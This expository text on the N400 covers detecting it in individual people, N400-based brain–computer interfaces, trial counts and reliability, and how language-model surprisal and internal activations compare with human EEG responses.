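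## Detecting the N400 in one person, and finding a word that person has in mind

Each student's N400 needs to be checked because an effect that is obvious in a group average can be undetectable in many of the group's members. This is a problem for any test of a single subject, whether a person or a language model. It also affects designers of brain–computer interfaces, which let people operate a computer through brain activity alone, because each device has one user at a time. Some of these designers have tried to use the N400 to find out which word a user is thinking of. Among experiments on people, theirs come closest to reading a concept that the subject has not stated.

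### Guessing a word from brain responses

The method resembles the game of twenty questions. The user thinks of a word, the target. The computer shows a series of probe words and estimates from the EEG whether each one is related to the target. Unrelated words should produce a larger N400. If "pet" and "bark" seem related to the target and "birch tree" and "narrow" don't, the target may be "dog".

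For this to work, the computer must classify the response to a single presentation of a word, without averaging out the noise. Geuze, van Gerven and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Semantic Priming at the Single-Trial Level*, tested whether that is possible under easy conditions. Twelve Dutch speakers saw 400 pairs of words and silently judged whether each pair was related. Half the pairs were closely associated, such as "needle" and "thread". The researchers matched the related and unrelated pairs for word frequency and length, so a classifier could not succeed by detecting rare or long words. The first word of each pair stayed on the screen for two seconds, and the second followed a second and a half later, so participants hardly had to hold anything in memory.

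For each participant, the researchers trained a classifier on one second of EEG recorded after the second word of each pair. The input was 2,048 numbers, from 64 electrodes at 32 points in time. On pairs it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the participant, and beat chance for all 12. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained it only on other people's data, accuracy fell to between 51% and 63% but still beat chance for 11 of the 12, so people share part of the signal. These accuracies are low for a brain–computer interface. Geuze and colleagues cite 77% to 85% for the P300, the positive wave that follows a surprising or sought-after stimulus, when users look straight at the item they want.

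An experiment by Dijkstra, Farquhar and Desain (2019), in *Electrophysiological responses of relatedness to consecutive word stimuli*, was closer to the game. Participants read a target word, said it aloud and kept it in mind while up to ten probe words appeared, about one every 1.35 seconds. They silently decided whether each probe was related to the target, and at the end of the series pressed a button to answer for the last one. No probe word appeared twice, because repetition shrinks the N400.

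The N400 effect was about as large for the ninth and tenth probe words as for the first, so people still had the target in mind after the words in between. This helps the method, but the classifier was right about single probe words only 58% of the time on average, with a range from 50% to 72%. For 7 of the 19 participants whose data the researchers could classify, the result was indistinguishable from chance.

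The classifier tended to do better for participants whose button presses agreed with the researchers' own labels (the correlation was 0.58). These people may have been better at keeping the target in mind, or their associations may have been more conventional. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who wants to test concepts this way. The labels for related words came from a database of other people's associations, so the method works out which word a person has in mind by assuming that the word has the usual relations. In a test of concepts, the experimenter knows the word and wants to find out whether its relations are the usual ones for this subject. A poor match between the responses and the database could mean either that the person was thinking of something else or that they understand the word differently, so the experimenter has to be sure that the person was thinking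 of the target before drawing conclusions about how they understand it.

One experiment tried to find out which meaning of a word a person had in mind. In their review of N400-based interfaces, Dijkstra and colleagues describe how Golenia and colleagues gave people an ambiguous search term, such as "bass", and recorded EEG while they looked at pictures of the fish and of the musical instrument. Pictures of the wrong kind of bass should have produced a larger N400, as mismatched pictures do in other experiments, but there was no N400 effect. After 500 milliseconds, however, pictures of the *intended* meaning produced a more negative voltage than pictures of the other meaning, and a classifier could use this difference to tell which meaning the person wanted. The reviewers have no clear explanation for the missing N400. If Golenia and colleagues had looked only for an N400, they might have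 concluded that the intended meaning made no difference to the response.

The same review mentions an experiment that tested knowledge people already had, rather than a word they had just been given. Participants read material about Harry Potter, and the size of their N400 effect correlated with how familiar they said they were with the stories. The reviewers worry that somebody could use this approach to extract political or religious beliefs without a person's consent. They also point out that a user can more easily defeat a system that looks for the word currently in mind, presumably by thinking of something else, than one that tests for long-standing knowledge. But a correlation across a group doesn't show that the N400 can reliably reveal what one reader knows, because some devoted fans could have had small effects without abolishing the correlation.

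### Adding up weak evidence

An accuracy of 58% can still be useful if there are enough probe words. Suppose that the computer only has to decide whether a person is thinking of "dog". It shows *n* words related to dogs, where *n* is odd, and answers yes if it classifies more than half of them as related to the target. If each classification is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

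P(majority right) = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. At *p* = 0.58, the majority is right about 79% of the time with 25 words and about 95% of the time with 101. At *p* = 0.72, which was the best participant's accuracy, 25 words are enough for about 99%. At *p* = 0.5 no number of words helps, and that was roughly the situation for a third of the participants.

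Independence is a strong assumption. If the person's attention drifts for half a minute, or if they have never thought of dogs as pets, many responses will be wrong for the same reason, and the formula will greatly overstate how certain the result is.

Finding one word among many takes much more evidence than a yes or no. A convenient way to see how much is to count bits, as with surprisal. When "related" and "unrelated" are equally likely, a classification that is right with probability *p* provides

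1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This comes to 0.0185 bits at 58% accuracy and 0.145 bits at 72%. Singling out one of 105 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 105, or about 6.7 bits. Even with an ideal choice of probe words, then, a person with average accuracy would need to see around 360 of them, while the best participant would need about 46. (A classifier that also reports how confident it is can do somewhat better.)

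Dijkstra and colleagues also got discouraging results from a simulation. They used each participant's accuracy to generate responses to longer series of probe words, then tried to recognise the correct series among 105 candidates, each with its own pattern of related and unrelated words. The correct series had an average rank in the top three for no participants after 25 probe words, two after 50, and only five after 100. Real users would also tire and lose concentration. But a system that chose each probe word based on earlier responses could need fewer of them.

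Finding the word a person has in mind looks more feasible when there are only a few candidates. The review describes an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues in which people chose one of five categories and then looked at words from all five, while an eye tracker recorded which word they were reading. After about 100 words, the computer ranked the correct category at 1.68 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 3. A test of a person's concept of lying would also have few candidates, perhaps only a concept that requires an intention to mislead and one that doesn't. But both concepts apply to most of the same cases, so only a few stories would provide any evidence.

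### People with no detectable N400 effect

Testing whether a person shows a reliable N400 effect in the average of all their trials is easier than classifying single responses, but surprisingly few researchers report it. Cruse and colleagues (2014) did, and they varied both the material and the task. Participants heard 100 words per condition. The results below are from the review by Dijkstra and colleagues, with percentages converted to numbers of people.

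| Material | Task | People with a detectable N400 effect |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs related by shared features | give a response to each pair | 9 of 12 |
| Word pairs related by shared features | decide silently | 7 of 12 |
| Word pairs related by shared features | none | 0 of 12 |
| Word pairs that people commonly associate | none | 6 of 12 |
| Sentences with fitting or ill-fitting endings | none | 2 of 12 |

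The N400 was detected in fewer people with sentences than with associated pairs, although sentences usually produce the larger effect. With 12 people per row, some of the differences could be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why the same kind of word pair gave 9 detections out of 12 when people had to respond and none when they had no task. The N400 may not depend on a person's answers, but it is much easier to detect in people who are trying to answer.

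The detection rate also depends on the statistical method. Bostanov and Kotchoubey found an N400 effect in 67% of 36 people with one test and in 94% with another. Sculthorpe-Petley and colleagues, who played 100 people only 30 sentences per condition, detected the effect in 26% of them with a standard test. When they trained a classifier on the averaged responses of 99 people and applied it to the hundredth, it labelled 92% of the averages correctly. The reviewers caution that this figure counts each person's averages for fitting and ill-fitting words separately. If the classifier labels only one of the two correctly, it's unclear whether that person has shown an N400 effect.

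These rates matter for patients who cannot speak or move in response to a question after a brain injury. Doctors want to know whether such patients understand what people say to them, and an N400 effect would be evidence that they do. Kotchoubey and colleagues tested 76 patients who were either minimally conscious or in what used to be called a vegetative state, and found an N400 effect in 14% to 23% of them, depending on the group and the material. In a small comparison group of conscious patients with severe brain damage, the rates were 22% for word pairs and 14% for sentences, no higher than in the others. Some of the conscious patients may have had trouble with language, but it seems unlikely that four out of five understood nothing.

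Schoenle and Witzke, by contrast, reported an N400 effect in 90% of 54 conscious patients with brain injuries. They used twice as many stimuli per condition, 100 instead of 50, and had experts inspect the averaged waveforms by eye. Lenient judgment by the experts may not explain the high rate. When Steppacher and colleagues used both expert inspection and a statistical test on patients in a vegetative state, the experts found the effect in 15% and the test found it in 32%. It's hard to say which figure is more accurate, because nobody knows independently which of these patients understood the words. Patients who showed an N400 were, however, more likely to recover.

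### Children who understood the sentences

Studies of healthy children avoid this uncertainty, because the children can show that they have understood. Petit, Badcock and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an individualised neural assessment of receptive language in children*, wanted a test for children who don't speak, including some autistic children, and first tried it on children without language difficulties. Sixteen children aged 6 to 12 listened to 56 sentences with fitting endings, such as "she wore a necklace around her neck", and 56 made senseless by swapping the endings. They heard the whole set twice. Each final word was the same recording in both conditions. As a game, the children counted the senseless sentences in each block, and they were 96% correct.

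The group had a clear N400 effect. Only 9 of the 16 children had one individually at the electrodes chosen in advance, even though the children's counts showed that they had noticed almost every senseless ending. In a separate experiment with pairs of associated words, 7 of 15 had one.

The effect's position on the scalp and its timing varied considerably from child to child. A conventional analysis tests for the N400 where and when it appears in the average person, so it will miss a child whose response is further forward or later. Petit and colleagues therefore also used a multivariate analysis, which takes all electrodes and time points together. For each child, they trained a classifier to distinguish fitting from senseless endings, leaving out one final word at a time and testing the classifier on it. To estimate chance accuracy, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times with shuffled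 labels. They counted a child as showing a difference only if the true labels gave better accuracy than 95% of the shuffled ones.

This analysis detected a difference in 14 of the 16 children (88%) for sentences, when chance alone would produce about one. For word pairs it did worse than the conventional analysis, detecting a difference in only 4 of 15.

The more flexible multivariate analysis is also less specific, because its classifier can use any difference between the EEG responses to fitting and senseless endings, which need not be an N400. In the sentence experiment, each senseless ending also required the child to add one to a running count, and counting could itself affect the EEG. A later experiment gives some support to this concern. In *Unconstrained multivariate EEG decoding can help detect lexical-semantic processing in individual children* (2020), Petit, Badcock and colleagues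 dropped the counting. Twenty children aged 9 to 12 judged each sentence silently and had to report their answer on only about one trial in seven. They also watched cartoons of the sentences, which the researchers had hoped would strengthen the effect. The children's answers were 97% correct, but the multivariate analysis now found a difference in only 13 of the 20 children, and the conventional analysis in 8. In five children, neither analysis found a difference.

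Petit and colleagues suggest that counting kept the earlier children more attentive, or that the cartoons distracted the later ones. The experiments also differed in the number of repetitions, the ages of the children and the way the sentences were recorded, so we can't be sure that the counting explains the drop. Still, an experimenter who wants to measure a response to meaning would do better with a task that requires participants to do the same thing after both kinds of ending.

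A missing N400 effect can therefore have several causes besides a failure to understand. The person may have paid little attention to the meaning of the words. For example, people who only have to judge the size of the letters may show no N400 effect. The effect may also be present at an unexpected time or place, or another brain wave may have cancelled it.

This kind of cancellation could well differ between people. Kos, van den Brink and Hagoort (2012), in *Individual Variation in the Late Positive Complex to Semantic Anomalies*, recorded EEG from 72 people who read Dutch sentences such as "Whipped cream tastes anxious and creamy". The group had a strong N400 effect. Between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the odd word, about half the readers had a positive response and the other half a negative one, a split that the group average largely concealed. The variation was related to their responses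 to grammatical errors, so it probably reflects a lasting difference in how they process sentences. Neither working memory nor the predictability of the sentences explained it. In some readers, the positive wave may begin early enough to hide part of the N400.

### Noise and the number of trials

The simplest explanation for a missing N400 is that the recording was too noisy. Averaging reduces noise at a known rate, so it is possible to work out how often this should happen. If the voltage in the N400 window varies from trial to trial with standard deviation SD, the standard error of the average over *N* trials is

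SE = SD / √*N*.

The N400 effect is a difference between two such averages, and their errors combine. With *N* trials in each condition,

SE(difference) = SD × √(2/*N*), and *z* = effect / SE(difference).

The signal-to-noise ratio here is *z*, the size of the effect in standard errors. By the usual convention, an effect counts as detected when the measured *z* is beyond ±1.96, which happens by chance in 5% of cases where there is no effect.

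If that SD is 10 µV (an illustrative figure, which will vary with the person and the equipment), the 1.9 µV difference between unrelated and related words has a standard error of 2 µV with 50 trials per condition, so *z* is about 0.95. With 400 trials per condition, the standard error falls to 0.71 µV and *z* rises to about 2.7. Random noise makes the measured *z* vary around these values, so the chance of exceeding 1.96 is about 16% with 50 trials and 77% with 400.

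Real data show a similar pattern. In their review, Dijkstra and colleagues took the recordings from the experiment with remembered target words and drew random samples of different sizes from each person's trials. They detected an N400 effect in 15 of 19 people (79%) with 400 trials per condition, but in only about 6 (32%) with 50. Only the amount of data differed, so a shorter experiment would have failed to detect the effect in about nine of the 15 people.

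The calculation is close to the observed rate at 400 trials but underestimates it at 50. One likely reason is that it assumes the same 1.9 µV effect for everyone. Some people have effects large enough to detect in 50 trials, while others have effects so small that even 400 may not be enough. The reviewers' test also combined data from many electrodes and time points, which the formula leaves out.

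The formula can be turned around to find how many trials an experimenter needs. To detect an effect four times out of five, its true size has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

*N* = 2 × (2.8 × SD / effect)².

The table applies this to three effects from the earlier sections, again with an SD of 10 µV.

| Contrast | Effect at or around Pz | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent and congruent sentence endings | 5.2 µV | about 60 |
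| Unrelated and related word pairs | 1.9 µV | about 430 |
| Words that clash or agree with the reader's values | 0.5 µV | about 6,300 |

These figures are rough because the effects come from different experiments and time windows, but they suggest that noise can't explain every failure to detect an N400 effect. Around 60 trials should usually be enough to detect a strong sentence effect, yet Cruse and colleagues played people 100 sentences of each kind and detected an N400 effect in only 2 of 12. The effect was probably much smaller because the listeners had no task. Differences in noise also didn't clearly explain which children showed an effect. Petit and colleagues estimated each child's measurement error and found no significant correlation with the size of the N400 effect or the accuracy of the classifier, although 20 children are too few to rule out a correlation.

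The last row of the table is the most discouraging for reading a person's convictions. At one sentence every ten seconds, 12,600 trials would take 35 hours. Each trial would also need a different sentence, and nobody can write thousands of natural, distinct statements about euthanasia. This shortage would affect a test on a language model too, as discussed in the section on designing the test.

### Reliability and choices of analysis

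Even when an N400 effect is detectable, its size may not be a stable characteristic of the person. Petit and colleagues checked this by measuring each child's effect once from the odd-numbered trials and once from the even-numbered ones. The two measurements correlated at 0.55 for word pairs and 0.56 for sentences. Each used only half the data, and a standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the full measurement as

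2*r* / (1 + *r*) = (2 × 0.55) / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.71.

That is respectable for comparing groups but weak for judging an individual, because about 29% of the variation between children would be measurement error. Both halves also came from the same session. A session on another day would add differences in alertness, cap fit and familiarity with the task, so agreement between days could well be lower.

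The size of the effect also depends on the analyst's choices. Researchers choose a reference electrode, against which they measure the voltage at the others, and a baseline, the stretch of recording before the word whose average voltage they treat as zero. They also choose filters, a time window, a set of electrodes and a rule for throwing out trials spoiled by blinks. Each choice has several acceptable options, so a researcher may, perhaps without meaning to, settle on a combination that gives the expected result. If ten analyses each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real analyses of the same recording overlap, so the true chance for ten would be lower, but researchers have far more than ten to choose from.

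Other researchers can judge how much this matters only if they know which choices were made. In *How to do Better N400 Studies* (2021), Šoškić, Jovanović and colleagues reviewed 132 articles on N400s to pictures. Almost all gave the time window, but only 77% stated the baseline length and 80% adequately described the reference. Members of the same group later processed one N400 dataset with 14 procedures representative of published work and found that most of the choices, including the baseline and the reference, affected at least some results.

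The best-known replication dispute in the field involved the baseline too. DeLong and colleagues had reported that readers anticipate particular words. If a reader expects the word "kite", for example, the article "an" should be surprising even before the noun appears, because "an" cannot come before "kite". DeLong's team found that the N400 varied with predictability for articles as well as nouns. In 2018 Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories, with a preregistered analysis plan, and replicated the effect on nouns but not on articles. An N400-style test of a concept would need to detect something more like the effect on articles, a slight change in how well an otherwise acceptable word fits. After Nieuwland and colleagues had posted a preprint, it emerged that the two teams had used baselines of different lengths. According to Šoškić and colleagues, the original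 paper had not mentioned its baseline, and the replicators learned what it was only by corresponding with DeLong's team.

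## How well language models predict the N400

Recordings from one person are noisy, but researchers can pool recordings from many readers. They run the same sentences through a language model and test whether a value computed for each critical word predicts the size of the N400. This value is usually surprisal, but it can also come from the model's activations. If the match is close, lessons about the N400 should also apply to models, including the warning that association can hide a clash in meaning.

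The test is a regression. In simplified form, the voltage in the N400 window on a single trial is

voltage = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × surprisal + *b*₂ × word frequency + participant and sentence effects + noise.

The coefficient *b*₁ should be negative, because a more surprising word should produce a more negative voltage. Researchers fit the equation with and without the surprisal term and compare the two fits, usually with the statistic

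χ² = 2 × (ln *L*₁ − ln *L*₀),

where *L*₁ and *L*₀ are the likelihoods of the recorded voltages with and without the term. If surprisal were irrelevant, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A large χ² shows that the relationship is very unlikely to be a fluke, but not that it is strong, since even a weak relationship gives a large value when there are thousands of trials.

### Surprisal against cloze probability and word similarity

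Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, make the best case that surprisal and the N400 measure the same thing. They recorded EEG from 50 people and analysed responses to 125 sentence openings, such as "It's hard to admit when one is", each with four possible endings. The averages below are for all 125 openings, and the plausibility scale runs from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

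| Ending | Example | Cloze probability | Plausibility rating | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 | smallest |
| Related to the most expected | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 | almost as small |
| Unrelated to it but sensible | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 | larger |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 | largest |

The researchers took surprisal from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). To measure association, they used GloVe and fastText, two systems that give each word a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. They compared the ending's vector **e** with the average **c** of the vectors for the preceding words:

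similarity = (**e** · **c**) / (|**e**| |**c**|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Surprisal predicted the N400 best (χ² = 126.6), followed by plausibility ratings (114.5), fastText similarity (49.1), cloze probability (31.6) and GloVe similarity (30.6). Once surprisal was included, the other measures added almost nothing (χ² = 0.4 for either kind of similarity and 1.9 for plausibility). Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the apparent effects of plausibility and association may be effects of how predictable a word is.

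This result could also arise if the brain responds to plausibility and word similarity separately rather than predicting words. GPT-3's surprisal correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of implausibility and at −0.61 with fastText similarity, so it already contains much of what these measures capture and would make them redundant in either case. Surprisal also predicted the N400 least well where association had the most influence. People's N400s to words like "incorrect" were almost as small as those to words like "wrong", and GPT-3's surprisal did not fully reproduce that similarity.

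Larger comparisons confirm that surprisal does better than cloze. *Contextualized Representations from LLMs Explain Unique Variance in Language Processing* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight English datasets with 492 participants and 58,353 recorded responses. Surprisal from two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved on the predictions from cloze probability, with χ² values of 374 and 381. Giving the models the sentences participants had read earlier in the experiment improved the predictions slightly more.

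Part of the advantage comes from surprisal's ability to rank words that all have a cloze probability of zero. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested this on reading times. They replaced the exact probabilities from GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, with counts from a sample of its completions, matched in size to the human sample. The coarser numbers predicted reading times less well. GPT-2's ability to tell apart similar words and rare words also contributed to the advantage, but Nair and Oh leave open whether human readers make such fine distinctions.

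### Whether better models match it better

If surprisal predicts the N400 because both reflect good guesses about the next word, models that guess better might match the N400 better. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, tested this on data from nine published N400 studies. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers saved copies throughout training, so the match can be tracked over time. For the first 2 billion tokens, surprisal predicted the N400 poorly, with no improvement. After that, the match got better with more training and with larger models.

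For reading times, by contrast, the match improved over the first 2 billion tokens and then deteriorated, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute this kind of decline to models becoming much better than people at predicting words, because of their enormous training data and superior memory. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading times depend mostly on which words commonly follow one another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which leaves little time to work out how it fits the whole sentence. Pythia's predictions most resemble those based on simple counts of word sequences at about 2 billion tokens, which is also when they match reading times best. Further training mainly makes the models' text more coherent in meaning, and only this later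 progress improves the match to the N400.

This trend favors using the N400 as a guide to testing concepts, but it may not hold for every brain measure or every model. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models are worse at predicting functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot may also weaken the match. In *EEGym*, an MIT student project with about 46,000 trials from 98 people, Hutchinson, Baek and Cy found that models trained only to predict text did better than models also trained to follow instructions. A test of stated concepts would usually involve a model trained to follow instructions.

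### Three experiments that separate association from expectancy

In ordinary text, a likely next word is usually also associated with the words before it, so a measure that doesn't distinguish expectancy from association can still predict the N400 well. In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) looked at three German experiments that separated the two.

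The first was the experiment by Aurnhammer and colleagues, in which association and expectancy both affected the N400 but only expectancy affected the P600. In its sentences, somebody sharpened or ate an axe. Before the word "axe" came a clause about stacking wood, which is associated with axes, or about watching a film, which isn't. The second was the experiment about the menu and the restaurant. The third repeated a word such as "tourist" several times in a paragraph to associate it strongly with the context, then continued with somebody dismissing, weighing or signing the tourist. The N400 did not differ between these versions, but the P600 grew as they became less plausible.

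Krieger and colleagues computed surprisal with three German models. LeoLM has 13 billion parameters, GerPT-2 large has 876 million and GerPT-2 has 176 million. LeoLM was trained on 595 gigabytes of German text, compared with 18 for the other two.

For every participant, electrode and moment in time, the researchers then fitted the equation

voltage = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × surprisal + error

to all the trials. They did not tell the regression which version of the sentence each trial belonged to. Afterwards they averaged the predicted voltages for each version and compared them with the real averages. Because the equation is linear, the predicted difference between versions A and B at time *t* is, for each participant,

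*b*₁(*t*) × [mean surprisal (A) − mean surprisal (B)].

For surprisal to reproduce the brain's response to the menu passages, *b*₁ can't be zero at 400 milliseconds, because the apartment version produced a large N400 effect. The equation then predicts no N400 difference between entering and leaving the restaurant only if "menu" has the same surprisal in both versions. But with equal surprisal, it also predicts no difference at any later time, so it misses the P600. A single number per word therefore cannot match both components on these sentences. It was still unclear whether surprisal would reliably match at least one of them.

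It did not. These are the results for the N400:

| Sentences | People | LeoLM | GerPT-2 large | GerPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening or eating an axe | larger for unexpected and for unassociated words | expectancy effect, but little association effect when the word is expected | close to the human pattern | right order, but too little effect of expectancy |
| Opening a menu after leaving rather than entering | no increase | increase | very small increase | no increase |
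| Weighing or signing a tourist rather than dismissing one | no increase | increase | increase | slight increase |

LeoLM and GerPT-2 large reproduced the effect of expectancy on the P600 in the axe sentences, but they also predicted a small effect of association that people did not show. In the tourist sentences, the models separated the plausible version from the other two but did not reproduce the further increase in the P600 from weighing to signing.

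The large N400 in the apartment version of the menu passages probably hid the P600, so the researchers first corrected the data. They fitted the voltages using ratings of plausibility and association, then held association at its average to isolate the effect of plausibility. The corrected data showed a P600 in both implausible versions, but none of the three models reproduced it adequately.

These failures are easy to miss with the usual statistics. Surprisal from every model significantly improved the prediction of voltage in every experiment and both time windows, with one exception (GerPT-2 and the N400 to the tourist). A predictor can pass such a test by getting some differences right, even if it also predicts differences that are not in the data. Surprisal may have succeeded in earlier work partly because it is sensitive to association, as the N400 is.

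Krieger and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely on association when they haven't been trained on enough text to learn which events are plausible. The researchers expect better models to do this less, and so to track the P600 more closely than the N400. LeoLM did have the best overall fit in the P600 window for the axe and menu experiments, but GerPT-2, the smallest model, had the best fit for the tourist experiment.

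This expectation could be compatible with Michaelov and Bergen's finding that better models predict the N400 better. A better estimate of expectancy should improve the match to the N400 when expectancy and association go together, but it can worsen the match when an experiment sets them against each other.

### When the model responds and readers do not

LeoLM's surprisal for "menu" rises when John has left the restaurant, while the human N400 does not. A researcher who treated the N400 as the standard for how well a word fits could take this as evidence that the model understands restaurant visits or menus differently from people. But people's P600 shows that they noticed the problem too, so a mismatch test that compares surprisal with the N400 could easily raise a false alarm even if the underlying concepts are the same.

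Choosing whichever measure best matches the N400 would be worse. For the menu passages, that measure is surprisal from GerPT-2, which hardly differs between leaving and entering. Such a measure would probably also miss the difference between an honest mistake and a deliberate deception. LeoLM's surprisal matches the N400 less well here because it reflects the clash in meaning, but a test of concepts needs a measure that reflects that clash.

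Correlating with the N400 is therefore not enough to qualify a measure for the proposed test. The measure also has to respond to meaning in the model under test, on sentences where the answer is known and association is equal. Matching for association matters even with large models, because LeoLM's surprisal for "axe" still depended partly on whether the preceding clause was about wood.

### Measuring the change inside the model

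Surprisal is also limited because it is calculated from the model's output probabilities. A developer who suspects that a model's words do not reflect its concepts will want a measure from an earlier stage of the model's processing. Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024) make a similar objection to surprisal as an explanation of the brain's response in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*. They argue that many different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so surprisal reveals little about which one did.

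Their alternative is the update measure, the total change in a layer's activations from one word to the next. If *aᵢ*(*n*) is the activation of unit *i* after word *n*, then

update(*n*) = Σᵢ |*aᵢ*(*n*) − *aᵢ*(*n* − 1)|.

Suppose a layer has three units, with activations of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5 after one word and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5 after the next. The update is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9, so increases in some units don't cancel decreases in others.

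Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland's network, described earlier, used this measure to simulate 16 N400 effects. They had trained it on a small artificial language, so it could not process the sentences from real experiments. *Meaning in brains and machines* (Lindborg and Rabovsky, 2021) applied the idea to GPT-2, which can process any English sentence. In one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, the update in GPT-2 corresponded to several N400 effects but could not account for all of them.

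The measure is harder to interpret in GPT-2 than in Rabovsky's network, which maintains a single representation of the sentence and revises it at each word. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and computes a separate hidden state for each token. Subtracting one state from the next therefore compares two different words, whose states may differ a lot just because one is a noun and the other an article, for instance. A few units with very large activations can also dominate the sum. Comparing the same final word after two contexts that end in the same way reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

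Lopopolo and Rabovsky avoided this difficulty by training a larger version of the original type of network on real text to work out who did what to whom in each sentence. They also trained a next-word predictor of similar design on the same text, so that differences in training data could not explain the results. The first network's update and the second's surprisal each predicted the N400, even after controlling for the other. The effect of the update also lasted beyond the usual N400 window.

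The better measure seems to vary from person to person. *Interindividual differences in predicting words versus sentence meaning* found that some readers' N400s followed only the update, some only surprisal, and some both. Following only surprisal was clearly not the most common pattern. Readers with a weak surprisal effect tended to have the strongest update effect. If readers do differ in this way, a language model that matches the average reader well could match many individual readers poorly, and it is not obvious which readers a model should resemble.

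### Comparing patterns of similarity

The update reduces a whole layer to one number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) keeps more of the information by testing whether sentences that produce similar activity in a layer also produce similar activity in the brain. It doesn't require matching the model's units to electrodes.

For example, three sentences could begin "He spread the warm bread with" and end in "butter", "jam" or "socks", with average voltages of +3, +2 and −6 µV in the N400 window. In the brain data, the dissimilarity between two sentences is the difference between their voltages. In the model, it is commonly 1 minus the cosine between their hidden states. The table shows invented values for two layers.

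| Pair | Difference in voltage | Dissimilarity in layer A | Dissimilarity in layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter and jam | 1 µV | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| butter and socks | 9 µV | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| jam and socks | 8 µV | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The final step is to correlate the columns, usually by rank. Layer A puts the pairs in the same order as the voltages, so its correlation with them is 1. In layer B, "butter" is closer to "socks" than to "jam", and the correlation is −0.5. Three pairs are too few for a real study, since a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six. *n* sentences give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 sentences give 4,950. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) shows how to repeat the calculation at every layer, comparing each layer's similarities with a reference set.

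*LLMs Electrified* applied RSA to a German experiment whose results followed the same pattern as those for the axe sentences. Earlier layers of the model correlated more strongly with association, and deeper layers with expectancy. Correlations with the N400 were stronger at early and intermediate layers, which fits the N400's sensitivity to association. Correlations with both the N400 and the P600 kept rising in the deeper layers.

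There is thus no single "N400 layer", and the result of a mismatch test could depend on which layer is used. At an early layer, "lie" might appear to fit the calendar story by association alone, while at a deeper layer the fit might depend on whether the speaker was honest.

The order of the layers resembles the order of events in the brain, where the N400 comes before the P600. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports a similar parallel for faster responses, with the time a reader first spends looking at a word corresponding best to earlier layers and the N400 to later ones. Retrieval–Integration theory, in which retrieval comes before integration, would predict something like this. But a language model's last layer has to produce next-word probabilities, so deeper layers should follow expectancy whether or not the model resembles a brain. The first layers start from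 the individual words, so it is unsurprising to find association there.

### Shared computation or shared word statistics

One explanation for these correlations is that brains and language models process words in a similar way. Training adjusts a language model to reduce its average surprisal on real text. If the brain also learns language by predicting and correcting its errors, and the N400 is the error signal, then surprisal and the N400 would correspond because both measure the prediction error that learning reduces. The finding that updates and surprisal both contribute to the N400 would fit this explanation if the brain makes errors in predicting sentence meaning as well as words.

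The other explanation is that the brain and the model respond to the same statistics of language, such as how common words are and which ones occur together, by different means. This can produce substantial correlations. If the N400 and a model's activations each correlate at 0.7 with some statistical property of words, and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Researchers can control only for properties they have measured. For example, Xiao and colleagues removed the influence of cloze probability from an RSA based on surprisal, and a correlation of about 0.3 remained.

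Comparisons between models make it hard to infer that a model and the brain share a mechanism. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) found that modern recurrent networks, which read word by word and carry forward a running summary, match or exceed transformers of similar size at predicting human responses to language. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, examined three transformers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to show which next words the model would favour if it stopped there. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and a small Pythia model correlated at 0.92 across thousands of sentence completions. But Pythia's probabilities for people's completions rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. If two transformers can produce nearly the same probabilities in different ways, a much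 weaker correlation between a model's probabilities and brain voltages is little evidence of how the brain processes language.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that the N400 also responds to pictures, gestures and everyday sounds. GPT-3 learned from text alone, so it could share at most the part of the process behind the N400 that deals with words.

The evidence so far favors the explanation from word statistics, although it remains plausible that the match arises because brains and models both predict words. The proposed test doesn't require a model to work like a brain. It is at greater risk if the model's signal reflects only word statistics, because the signal could then look right on nearly every ordinary sentence, where statistics and meaning agree, but fail on stories such as the one about the calendar.

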